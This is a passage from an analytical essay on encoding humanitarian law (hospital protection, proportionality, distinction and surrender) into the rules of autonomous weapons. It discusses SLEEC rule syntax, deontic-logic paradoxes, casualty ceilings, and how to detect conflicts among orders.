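None of these formulas includes time, yet the hospital rule depends on a deadline. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) is a rule language that handles both exceptions and deadlines. Researchers at York and Toronto developed it mainly for care robots and similar systems, so that lawyers and ethicists could read the rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for a home assistant: "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". Names that start with a capital, such as MealTime, are events, which happen at a moment, while names that start in lower case, such as userOccupied, are measures, which the system can read at any time.

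*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines what the clauses mean over a timed sequence of events.

| Clause | Meaning over time |
|---|---|
| when E and p | the rule applies each time event E occurs while condition p is true |
| then A within t | A must happen at some point in the next t |
| then not A within t | A must not happen at any point in the next t |
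| otherwise B within u | if A has not happened when t runs out, B must happen within u of that moment |
| unless q then C | if q is true when the rule is triggered, C replaces the original response |
| unless q | if q is true when the rule is triggered, the rule lapses |

A first attempt at Article 19 might look like this:

```
when StrikeRequested and targetIsHospital
then not Strike within 60 minutes
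unless harmfulUse then IssueWarning within 5 minutes
```

This is badly wrong. The exception replaces the original response, so misuse of the hospital removes the ban and leaves only the duty to warn. A drone could fire immediately, broadcast its warning four minutes later and comply with the rule. The logical translation avoided this because one of its lines can hold two duties joined by "and". In SLEEC the simplest cure is to split the ban from the warning:

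```
H1  when TargetCheck and targetIsHospital
    then not Strike within 1 second
    unless (harmfulUse and warningUnheeded)

H2  when StrikeRequested and targetIsHospital
         and harmfulUse and not warningGiven
    then IssueWarning within 5 minutes
    otherwise CancelRequest within 1 minute
```

Suppose the commander requests the strike at 12:00. H2 requires a warning by 12:05. If the transmitter fails, the duty to cancel begins at 12:05 and runs out at 12:06. If the drone sends the warning at 12:03 and allows half an hour, the ban in H1 continues until at least 12:33. The ban lapses at 12:33 only if the harmful use is still going on.

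The ban lasts one second because the software checks the conditions only when the trigger occurs. With a 60-minute limit, a ban triggered by a request at 12:00 would still forbid a strike at 12:40, after the warning had expired. It would be worse if the ban lapsed at 12:40 and the gunners removed their mortar at 12:41, because nothing would restore the hospital's protection until the next trigger. H1 is therefore triggered by TargetCheck, an event that the drone generates every second. If the time limit were left out, the ban would cover only the instant of the trigger, because the simplified form of SLEEC that the checking software uses treats a missing limit as zero.

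Published accounts also differ on how to read a chain of exceptions. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, a later exception counts only if the earlier one is true, although they note that another bracketing is possible. In Calinescu and colleagues' account, the outermost true exception alone determines the result. If H1 had listed harmfulUse and warningUnheeded as separate exceptions, and the gunners had left after the deadline, the hospital would be protected under the first reading, but the second would lift the ban. H1 avoids this problem by joining the two conditions with "and".

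The nested reading is sometimes less safe. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule that stops a medical robot from examining patients of a certain religion "unless userDirectsOtherwise unless medicalEmergency". Under the nested reading, the emergency would count only when the user had already directed otherwise, so the robot could not examine an unconscious patient.

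### Chisholm's puzzle in the air

An exception lifts a duty before anyone acts, but the duty to cancel or suspend an attack under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I can arise after launch, when the attacker discovers that the target is protected, such as a hospital. The launch may have been lawful if the attacker took every feasible precaution and was honestly mistaken. It still violates a coded rule that forbids all attacks on hospitals, and the software must then determine what to do next.

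Logicians call a duty that arises from the violation of another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties cause problems for standard deontic logic, which represents "ought" with the operator O. In Chisholm's example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact, he doesn't go.

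An invented military case has the same structure. A drone has released a glide bomb at a building it had identified as a warehouse and now identifies as a hospital. It can still divert the bomb by radioing an abort command, but its orders require radio silence when no attack on the hospital is under way. Let *a* mean that an attack on the hospital is under way and *r* that the drone transmits the abort command.

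1. O(¬*a*): there ought to be no attack on the hospital.
2. O(¬*a* → ¬*r*): it ought to be that if there is no attack, the drone stays silent.
3. *a* → O(*r*): if an attack is under way, the drone ought to transmit.
4. *a*: an attack is under way.
5. Standard deontic logic lets O pass through a conditional, so line 2 gives O(¬*a*) → O(¬*r*).
6. Lines 1 and 5 give O(¬*r*): the drone ought to stay silent.
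7. Lines 3 and 4 give O(*r*): the drone ought to transmit.
8. The logic also contains the principle ¬(O(*r*) ∧ O(¬*r*)), which rules out conflicting duties. Lines 6 and 7 contradict it.

*On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) notes that the no-conflict principle follows from the logic's axioms, so a programmer cannot just delete it. Yet a human pilot would see no inconsistency in these orders and would transmit at once. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) makes the same point about the original four sentences, which seem perfectly compatible. In both cases, the inconsistency comes from the translation into logic.

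Moving the O in line 2 or line 3 does not help much, because it removes the contradiction but leaves one of the orders adding nothing to the set. If line 3 becomes O(*a* → *r*), it already follows from line 1. Line 1 also implies O(*a* → ¬*r*), and a duty to drop a second bomb if the first is on its way. If line 2 becomes ¬*a* → O(¬*r*), it is true merely because its condition is false.

### Conditional and defeasible duties

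Conditional deontic logics replace the ordinary "if" with an operator made for duties. On a common definition, O(*r* | *a*) means that the drone transmits in the best of the situations in which an attack is under way. The four possibilities can be ranked from best to worst: no attack and silence, no attack and a needless transmission, an attack that the drone aborts, and an attack that it lets continue. The best situation overall has no attack, the best without an attack has silence, and the best with an attack has the abort command, so all the orders are consistent. *Deontic modality based on preference* also shows that Chisholm's sentences are consistent when conditional duties have their own connective.

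Even if the drone's orders are consistent, they don't settle whether it should transmit. One can still infer from the duty not to attack that the drone should stay silent, as it should when there is no attack, but one can also infer from the fact of the attack that it should transmit the abort. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists solutions that distinguish these two kinds of inference, and others that track how duties change over time. A weapon should act on the inference from the facts, because it can't undo the launch. Tracking duties over time leads to the same conclusion, since the duty of silence held before the release and the duty to abort holds after it.

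Defeasible logics instead treat a rule as a default that yields its conclusion only if nothing defeats it. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), a rule's conclusion about what ought to be the case must be consistent with the known facts. Once an attack is under way, the duty not to attack no longer yields a conclusion, so it cannot support an argument for silence, and only the duty to abort remains. The paper also applies its logic to an ordinary exception, in which one ought not to kill Fido the dog but ought to kill him if he is attacking a child.

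Treating both exceptions and breaches as defeated rules causes a problem for a weapon. Someone who kills the attacking dog has done nothing wrong, but a drone that has bombed a hospital may have broken the law even if it did everything right afterwards. If the software no longer derives that the attack was forbidden once it has happened, an investigator will not find the breach among the software's conclusions. A separate log then has to record the original prohibition and the time of the violation.

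A related puzzle affects the choice of weapon. In James Forrester's version, one ought not to kill, but if one does, one ought to kill gently. In standard deontic logic, whatever an obligatory act necessarily involves is also obligatory, and killing gently involves killing. The same problem arises with the order "if you attack the truck, attack it with the smallest effective weapon". If the drone attacks, it follows that it ought to attack with the smallest effective weapon, and therefore that it ought to attack, even though the strike was optional. Rules about precautions therefore need a conditional operator too, even when nobody has broken a rule.

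SLEEC avoids Chisholm's derivation because it has no O operator and each duty starts from an event. The duty to suspend is easy to write:

```
H3  when HospitalRecognised and strikeUnderway
    then SuspendStrike within 5 seconds
    otherwise AlertCommander within 10 seconds
```

Breaches of a ban are harder to handle because, in the simplified grammar, only a duty to do something can take an "otherwise". A duty that follows a forbidden strike, such as calling medics, therefore needs its own rule. Under the definitions in the satisfiability-checking paper by Feng and colleagues, a rule is conflicting if its trigger never occurs in any course of events that obeys the whole set. A rule for what to do after a forbidden strike has such a trigger, so the checker would report it as an error. H3 avoids this problem because its trigger is the discovery of the hospital, which can follow a launch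 that broke no coded rule at the time.

### When a new exception arrives

Legal reasoning with exceptions is non-monotonic, meaning that further information can cancel a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. For example, a drone's software infers from the presence of a hospital that it may not attack. It withdraws that conclusion when new data show that a mortar is firing from the roof and that the warning has expired. When the mortar leaves, the prohibition returns, and the software must also withdraw anything it inferred in the meantime, such as a release point or a choice of bomb. Arkin's governor handled part of this by rebuilding its list of facts for every proposed attack, but a check at launch can't account for changes that occur while the bomb is in the air.

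Lawyers cause a similar problem when they add an exception to the text. In the compiled hospital rule, another exception would mean rewriting the last line and adding a new one below it. The program's logic would still be classical, but a test that passed under the old last line might fail under the new one. A drone that took off before the change would also keep applying the old text, so investigators need to know which version it carried as well as which rule applied on the day of the strike.

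### Rules of engagement that execute

Several proposals turn such rules into running software. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) compiles SLEEC rules, including deadlines and "otherwise" duties, into a model that runs with the system. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the formal rules for Fluffy, a robot with a taser, are both the legal document and the constraint on the robot. Fluffy may use the taser only if a rule expressly permits it. SLEEC cannot state such a permission, because an exception without a response only ends the ban. With a single document, the programmer no longer interprets the rules separately, but people must still turn their intentions into formal text, and the robot's hardware must still carry out the conclusions.

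*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten rules of engagement for a checkpoint. One forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. The exception is again only an "unless" clause, which doesn't specify how much force is permissible once hostile intent is confirmed. None of the ten rules specifies what to do after a breach.

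*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents the most detailed legal design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It covers AI agents in general, including military ones. Lawyers or planners keep each clause in ordinary language and may pair it with a deterministic rule, one that always gives the same result for the same input. Before the agent acts, a component called the legal interlock evaluates the rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a responsible person, or forward to a central system. Machine learning may narrow the result but can never turn a denial into permission.

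For defence, a planner would write the mission order in its usual format and attach rules to its paragraphs, each stating the condition, the act permitted or forbidden, and any notice required. A legal officer would review the rules of engagement and the mission plan before they took effect. Some kinds of engagement could need separate approval from several officers. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Its onboard rules still apply when it loses its radio link, and its authority expires at preset limits. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

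AULA deliberately allows a rule's description and logical form to differ, as they did by accident in the governor's cultural property rule. Article 19 could keep its words about a reasonable time, while the paired rule forbids a strike until 30 minutes after the warning. Blycha and colleagues argue that this answers the objection that code cannot capture reasonableness, because the code no longer has to. This works well for a contract, where a court can apply the full standard later and award damages. It works less well for a hospital with 400 patients, because 30 minutes would not be enough time to evacuate them.

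AULA partly remedies this by letting the drafter add a person or a model to check the proposed act against the original wording. Doubtful cases then go to a responsible officer, even if the coded rule allows the act. This is little help when a drone has no radio link, unless its plan requires it to hold fire when nobody answers.

Blycha and colleagues accept that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents. They leave the judgments of distinction and proportionality with the commander and the legal officer. The weapon still needs the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires. In the hospital case, the legal officer would have to decide what evidence of misuse is enough and how long the warning should run, quite possibly before anyone knows which hospital is involved.

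## Proportionality and other standards that resist exact definition

Much of the hospital rule can be coded because many of its conditions are checkable facts, such as whether a warning has expired. Proportionality has no such list of conditions, only the word "excessive". *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical software, concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional.

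### What "excessive" requires

An attacker has to forecast the civilian harm and the military advantage, then decide whether the harm is excessive given the advantage. According to Chatham House (2018), forecasting the harm involves judging whether the attack would cause it and whether the attacker could have expected it. Software can do much of this forecasting, since it can model a blast and estimate how many people are in a building at a given hour, but deciding whether the harm is excessive is much harder to automate.

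Civilian harm may outweigh military advantage to some degree before it becomes excessive. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* repeats a lawyer's remark that the rule "is not a balancing test nor a scale resting at equilibrium", so a program that blocked every attack in which harm slightly outweighed advantage would be stricter than the law. Criminal law is more lenient than the rule itself. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall advantage. A program that took its limit from war-crimes judgments would therefore allow some attacks that the proportionality rule prohibits.

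Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting in Quebec of about 20 military, academic and government experts. One expert recalled that states put the word "excessive" in the treaty because they wanted an alternative to "proportionate", and that they kept it without much discussion. The report also cites an Israeli military manual, which states that there is no set formula for weighing civilian damage against military benefit. Knowing the wording of the test is of limited help in judging a particular strike. A sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for language models, describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians, but the correct answer only restates the rule and leaves open whether 15 is too many.

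*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) tries to calculate how much human control a weapon requires. It scores control on five dimensions, one of which is the ability to override the weapon. The required override score is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The required score on each of the other four dimensions is π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. If *R* is 15 and π is 0.85, the override score must reach about 0.93 and the overall score must reach 0.875, which implies that override carries 30% of the weight (0.3 × 0.933 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.875). If the target is certainly civilian, the overall requirement rises to 0.98.

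This converts a ratio into a requirement for better human control, but someone still has to define 15 units of advantage. The arithmetic alone would also allow a weapon with perfect control scores to attack a wholly civilian target, which the law prohibits. According to the paper, the framework only identifies the point at which an operation cannot comply and does not certify that any operation does.

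Lawyers have no formula for proportionality, so they ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information reasonably available at the time. The experts in Quebec disagreed about how objective this standard is. One thought it inherently subjective, even when commanders act rationally and in good faith, while another replied that the law cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation. According to the report, empirical research has found that people with military expertise may react in radically different ways to similar scenarios. The standard may be stricter for senior commanders, because they have more information. By the same reasoning, people who deploy a drone with access to all of a headquarters' data might have to meet a higher standard than an infantry patrol.

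According to the 1987 Red Cross commentary, some situations leave no room for doubt, and where there is reason to hesitate, the interests of civilians should prevail. A program could follow this advice by allowing an attack only when it is clearly lawful. People would still have to decide where the clear cases end, and before that they would have to settle several questions about the inputs.

- **Probability.** Suppose there is a 5% chance that 60 people are sheltering in a shed beside the target. The average forecast is three deaths, but the actual outcome would be none or 60. Some lawyers would weigh each value together with its likelihood, which still doesn't settle how much a small chance of a massacre should count.
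- **Whose lives.** Several of the experts held that "a life is a life" and that all civilian deaths weigh the same. *Collateral Kids* argues that the law, properly interpreted, gives more weight to the lives of children.
- **Repetition.** In 2000 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that many borderline attacks might be unlawful in their cumulative effect. A committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely by adding up. If a thousand drones each accept one civilian death, and each checks only its own strike, no check will ever consider the thousand deaths together.

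### Why a casualty ceiling is not the test

American forces once used a number called the non-combatant casualty value, or NCV. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this, the commander had to ask a higher authority before striking. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the NCV grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, when a military lawyer stopped a drone strike because nobody could prove who the four people around him were. US Central Command held a conference a few months later to agree on figures in advance. The threshold was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though it was 30 for Osama bin Laden.

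Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped direct the campaign against Islamic State, said he would wake General Lloyd Austin in the night to ask for authority when a strike needed a value of 15. He said Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. The number determined who had to be consulted, but the commander still had to judge proportionality.

The following invented cases show how far the ceiling and the law can diverge. The NCV is 10.

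| Strike | Expected civilian deaths | Military advantage | Under the NCV | Under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty army truck beside a market | 8 | slight | local commander may approve | almost certainly excessive, so forbidden |
| A launcher about to fire on a barracks of 300 soldiers | 8 | very large | local commander may approve | probably not excessive |
| The same launcher, with more people nearby | 14 | very large | needs higher approval | probably not excessive |

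The truck and the launcher in the first two rows have the same expected toll, so any ceiling treats them alike, although one strike is probably lawful and the other is not. Changing the ceiling to 5 or 20 would not help, because a ceiling does not account for military advantage. The table in Arkin's governor at least let the limit vary with the target's importance.

An NCV determines who may approve a strike, so software should use it to decide when to refer one. If expected deaths exceed the ceiling, the software should refer the strike to a higher authority, or hold fire if it has no radio link. If expected deaths fall below the ceiling, the software still has to apply the legal test. A designer who treated 8 expected deaths under a ceiling of 10 as permission to fire would give the machine a power that the commander never had. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses the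 NCV to set thresholds for acceptable harm in simulations with language models, which is reasonable for a benchmark but could mislead anyone who took those thresholds for the law.

The Pentagon stopped using the values in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, thinks low values reduced deaths by making commanders consider the people on the ground. David Deptula, a retired general, objects that a ceiling of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both could be right, since a policy can save civilians near the target and lead to more deaths elsewhere.

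A ceiling also depends on the forecast fed into it. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would not have approved it had he known. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, says that the military never checks its forecasts against actual deaths, and that in 2003 it used old census figures for Iraq. Encoding the proportionality test perfectly would not correct errors in the forecast.

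Approval levels can change quickly without any change to the treaties. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration lowered the level at which officers may authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Software that treated the old approval level as law would hinder a change that commanders are entitled to make. It would be much more dangerous for software to let commanders waive the law as if it were another approval level.

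### The argument that judgement cannot be codified

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that better engineering will never solve this problem. Their argument is about moral judgement in general, and proportionality is one instance of it. John Danaher's blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) lays it out in three lines:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles can capture it.
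2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

A further premise, from just war theory, is that anyone who decides to kill in war must be able to appreciate moral reasons and act on them.

For the second premise, the three philosophers draw on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a code was, applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles, such as John Stuart Mill, usually accept that applying them takes judgement. The term "excessive" is a good example, because for any fixed ratio of deaths to targets, a lawyer could probably find a case in which it gives an absurd answer.

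The first premise gets less defence and seems weaker. Programmers write step-by-step instructions, but as Danaher points out, these can tell a machine how to learn from sample cases without stating any moral principle. The system then has a kind of judgement that nobody has written down. Jenkins and Purves themselves wrote a year later, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), that advances in machine learning had made worries about machine "understanding" moot, because machines were outperforming people whether or not they grasped the meaning of their choices. They thereby conceded that the lack of an explicit code need not stop a machine from choosing well, but they did not retract the argument, since a machine might reach the conclusions of good judgement without exercising any.

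Schieman (2022) argues in *LAWS and the Law* that a machine trained on lawful attacks would, at best, learn something that closely resembles the law. It might learn that soldiers don't target civilians other things being equal, whereas the law forbids it categorically, and nobody could be confident which of the two it had learned. Engineers can reduce this risk for distinction by coding the categorical prohibition as a separate check on the learned system. They have no such rule to add for proportionality, and the training examples are also a problem. If experienced officers disagree radically about similar scenarios, the machine will learn from whichever officers labelled the data. Armed forces could help by recording their decisions and eventually releasing them, as some writers cited in Gisel's report have proposed.

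Another reply is that people make mistakes too. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to justify preferring the soldier to the people in the line of fire. But the number of wrong targets hit also depends on the number of attacks. If the machine is so cheap that its owners use it for 1,000 attacks where they would have sent soldiers on 100, it hits 50 wrong targets instead of the 20 the soldiers would have hit.

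Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines may make fewer factual and practical mistakes than humans. They object that a machine never acts for the right reasons, which they consider wrong even when it hits the right target. But they think other considerations, such as a large reduction in wrongful deaths, can outweigh this objection, and they do not call for an absolute ban. They also accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would, in that respect, be morally better than one that cannot.

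Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller quotes one critic who finds it conceptually problematic to compare how well people and machines comply with the law, and two others who call a side-by-side comparison unproductive. These critics may have good reasons to object to machine killing on other grounds, but anyone who argues that machines cannot comply with the law needs to say how well people comply.

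The recent human record of protecting civilians is poor. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official count for 2025, which excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. In 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed almost 170 people, most of them children. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* carries a report, based on unnamed officials, that the government had intelligence showing the building had become a school, but the people who planned the strike never received it. An autonomous weapon with the same records would probably have made the same mistake, unless its sensors recognised the children. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), Central Command warned in 2025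 that cutting its civilian-protection staff would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Operators of autonomous weapons would need such staff as much as pilots do.

The reply with the most practical support is that a weapon need not exercise judgement if its operators use it only where none is required. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, have fitted the usual definition of an autonomous weapon for decades. If an interceptor engages a missile over empty sea, the expected civilian harm is close to zero, so the proportionality test is easy to pass. Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted. In *Robots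 as “Evil Means”* (2016), he notes that even anti-personnel mines can defend a fixed installation if the minefield is marked and fenced to keep civilians out. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, which argues for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, would still allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that target equipment.

The restriction works only while the risk to civilians stays low. Fences fall down, and debris from an intercepted missile can land on a town, as Lundgren and Wood point out. Somebody has to decide beforehand that an area is safe enough, and that decision is itself a judgement about proportionality.

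### Surrender and taking part

Distinction is hard for a different reason. There may be no agreed answer to whether harm is excessive, but there is usually a fact about whether a man is trying to surrender. The machine has to infer that fact from what it can observe, and much of it concerns his intentions.

Raised hands are the textbook sign of surrender, but a soldier may also raise his hands to climb a wall. He may drop a rifle because he is giving up or because it has jammed. A wounded man crawling towards a weapon may be about to fire it or may just happen to be crawling that way. An enemy can also fake a surrender to lure soldiers closer, although the law forbids this. Armies often attack in ways that offer no chance to surrender, such as bombing from high altitude. But a drone hovering 20 metres above a soldier can see his hands, so its designers can hardly use that practice to justify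 not checking for surrender.

Civilians who take part in the fighting are an even harder case. They lose their protection only if their participation is direct, which under the Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance* of 2009 means that an act meets three conditions. It must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. That purpose is distinct from the person's private motives, but an autonomous agent must still infer it from camera images. A man digging beside a road at night, for example, may be planting a bomb or repairing a water pipe.

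Vehicles raise the same difficulty. Schieman describes rules of engagement that let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles even when they seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters had often used such vehicles to recover weapons. The two cases look the same in images and differ in the driver's purpose.

Even a good classifier can flag more civilians than participants in hostilities when participants are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 adults in a district are taking part in hostilities, and that a classifier correctly flags 95% of them and clears 95% of everyone else. It will flag about 9.5 participants and 49.5 civilians, so roughly five out of six people it flags are still protected from attack. An accuracy figure from a test range, where half the targets might be hostile, is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the flags would be in a village. A higher threshold would reduce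 the false alarms but miss more participants.

The legal category of direct participation is not completely settled either. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge of AI-Mediated Civilian Cyber Operations* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) considers a civilian who launches a team of autonomous hacking agents and walks away. The guidance requires the harm to follow in one causal step, but the agents' later decisions produce the harm. The civilian therefore counts as an indirect participant, whom nobody may attack, even though the rule was meant to cover people who personally join in. A machine that applied the guidance exactly would reach this result, though a lawyer might reach a different one.

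Engineers have a better chance of encoding distinction than proportionality, because they can measure errors in distinction. They can stage surrenders, film people digging for different reasons, and count how often the system is wrong. No similar test can show that a system was right to judge 14 deaths acceptable unless people first agree on the answer.

### A choice that no program can always compute

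Englert and colleagues look for a harder limit, where a right answer exists and all the information is available, but a computer still cannot always find the answer. They build up to it through a series of trolley problems. In the first, a runaway trolley will hit either children or workmen, so no choice is good. In the second, a villainess is about to redirect the trolley, and the agent shoots her without knowing that she is about to change her mind. In the third, she pulls the lever, but the switch has rusted, so the shot was unnecessary. People and robots both fail in these cases, because the future is not yet settled or a fact is hidden.

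Neither excuse applies in the fourth case. The villainess, apparently reformed, has written software to control the switch and hands over its full source code. A robot must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any input would make it send a trolley towards the workmen. She also truthfully promises that the program always finishes quickly.

The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can take every other program, together with its input, and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could build another that asked it about itself and then did the opposite. Englert and colleagues turn every halting question into a question about the switch:

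1. Take any program *B* and input *y*, and ask whether *B* ever stops on *y*.
2. Write switch software *A* that accepts any string of *n* symbols and simulates *B* on *y* for *n* steps.
3. If *B* stops within those steps, *A* executes the line that endangers the workmen. If not, *A* ends harmlessly.

*A* always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input, as promised. It reaches the dangerous line on some input if and only if *B* eventually stops. A robot that could always tell safe switch software from dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

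In the military version, drones land on self-driving vehicles and inspect the software that controls a convoy. The drones must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious, but no program can decide this correctly for every possible piece of software.

The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on ordinary attacks. It rules out any single method that works for every program, but doesn't show how often a decent method would fail on the programs people write. Englert and colleagues admit that the failures might be rare and contrived, and that even defining a "typical" case is surprisingly hard. The proof also requires inputs of unlimited length. A real controller has finite memory, so an inspector could in principle check every state, though this might take longer than the age of the universe.

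A drone could try one input after another and fire only when it found one that triggered the malicious line. It would never attack a harmless convoy, and given unlimited time it would catch every malicious one. In some cases, however, it could never conclude that a convoy was safe. For a weapon that holds fire by default, this is the better way to fail, although the drone might find the dangerous input only after the crash.

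Most decisions about force instead depend on facts about one place at one time, such as whether there are children in a courtyard. A theorem about all possible programs does not make such questions unanswerable. The result also does not favour human judgement, since Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what a person could do in the fourth case.

Their practical advice, which is more useful than the paradox, is that manufacturers should supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. This avoids the impossible task, because checking an existing proof is routine. They also fear that a government might excuse a war crime by citing the theorem and calling the failure provably unavoidable. Partly for that reason, they support a ban on autonomous weapons.

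### Who should make the judgement

Disagreement about these weapons is often more about when people must exercise judgement than about whether they should stay responsible. According to Blycha and colleagues, states have affirmed that decisions to use weapons must stay with people, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. These principles do not settle whether a commander may make the decision for a whole valley an hour before the strike.

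The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that this is often too early. It worries that users cannot reliably predict or limit what the weapon will do, and so cannot make the assessments the law requires. It would therefore ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, but only restrict others. This division roughly matches the difficulties described above, since a missile, unlike a person, has no intentions to read and cannot surrender. According to Anews, the committee regretted that November's conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on binding rules.

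The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has argued that machines lack the understanding of context needed to judge distinction and proportionality, a claim that better machines might one day disprove. It has also argued that letting a machine decide over life and death crosses a fundamental moral line, an objection that would stand however accurate machines became. The campaign now asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and for restrictions on the rest. It counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty at the conference.

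States content with existing law argue that the rules on proportionality and precautions already bind whoever launches a weapon, whatever its technology. On their view, an attack is already unlawful if the commander cannot foresee its effects well enough to judge them, so a new treaty would add nothing. This argument is good on what the law says but less convincing about enforcement, because a commander's forecast usually rests on secret information. The US directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also lets the state that uses the weapon decide how much judgment is appropriate.

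Arkin holds that a machine only has to do better than soldiers, and one of his suggestions avoids much of the difficulty with "excessive". As Schieman summarises it, designers could program robots to judge collateral harm more conservatively than people do. The software would not need to find the legal limit if it stayed well inside it, for instance by refusing any strike expected to kill a civilian. Its forecasts would still have to be right, and the designers would have to accept that it would pass up many lawful attacks. Passing up a parked truck may do little harm, but the same rule would stop a drone from destroying a launcher that was firing on a village if one shepherd was standing nearby.

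## Conflicts between rules and how to find them

Even if every term had a fixed meaning, a weapon's rules could still be impossible to obey together, because different people write them. A lawyer protects hospitals, a planner wants a convoy destroyed, and a signals officer restricts radio use. Each rule may be sensible on its own, and the conflict may go unnoticed until a drone is in a situation where all of them apply. By then, the drone may be out of contact with anyone who could resolve the conflict.

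### A conflict among three orders

In an invented example, three orders apply when a drone identifies an enemy convoy:

```
C1  when ConvoyIdentified
    then Engage within 10 minutes
    otherwise HandOver within 5 minutes

C2  when ConvoyIdentified and nearHospital
    then not Engage within 10 minutes

C3  when ConvoyIdentified and radioSilence
    then not HandOver within 15 minutes
```

C1 requires the drone to attack the convoy within ten minutes or, failing that, to hand the target over to another unit within the next five. C2 forbids the attack near a hospital. C3 forbids the handover under radio silence, because the drone would have to transmit.

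| Orders that apply | What the drone can do |
|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | hold fire for ten minutes, then hand over |
| C1 and C3 | attack within ten minutes |
| C2 and C3 | neither attack nor hand over |
| C1, C2 and C3 | nothing that obeys all three |

Suppose the drone identifies the convoy beside a hospital at 12:00, under radio silence. C2 rules out an attack until 12:10. C1 then requires a handover by 12:15, but C3 forbids one until after 12:15. A lawyer who compared the orders two at a time would miss this conflict, because any two of them can be followed together.

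The rules' time limits matter as much as their wording. If C3 lasted 12 minutes instead of 15, the drone could hand over at 12:13 and the conflict would disappear.

Only C1 requires the drone to act. Without it, the drone could comply with the other two by doing nothing. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that prohibitions also seem simpler for people, who find it easier to remember what not to do than what to do. Conflicts start when a commander adds duties, which a weapon needs to be useful.

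### Five kinds of flaw

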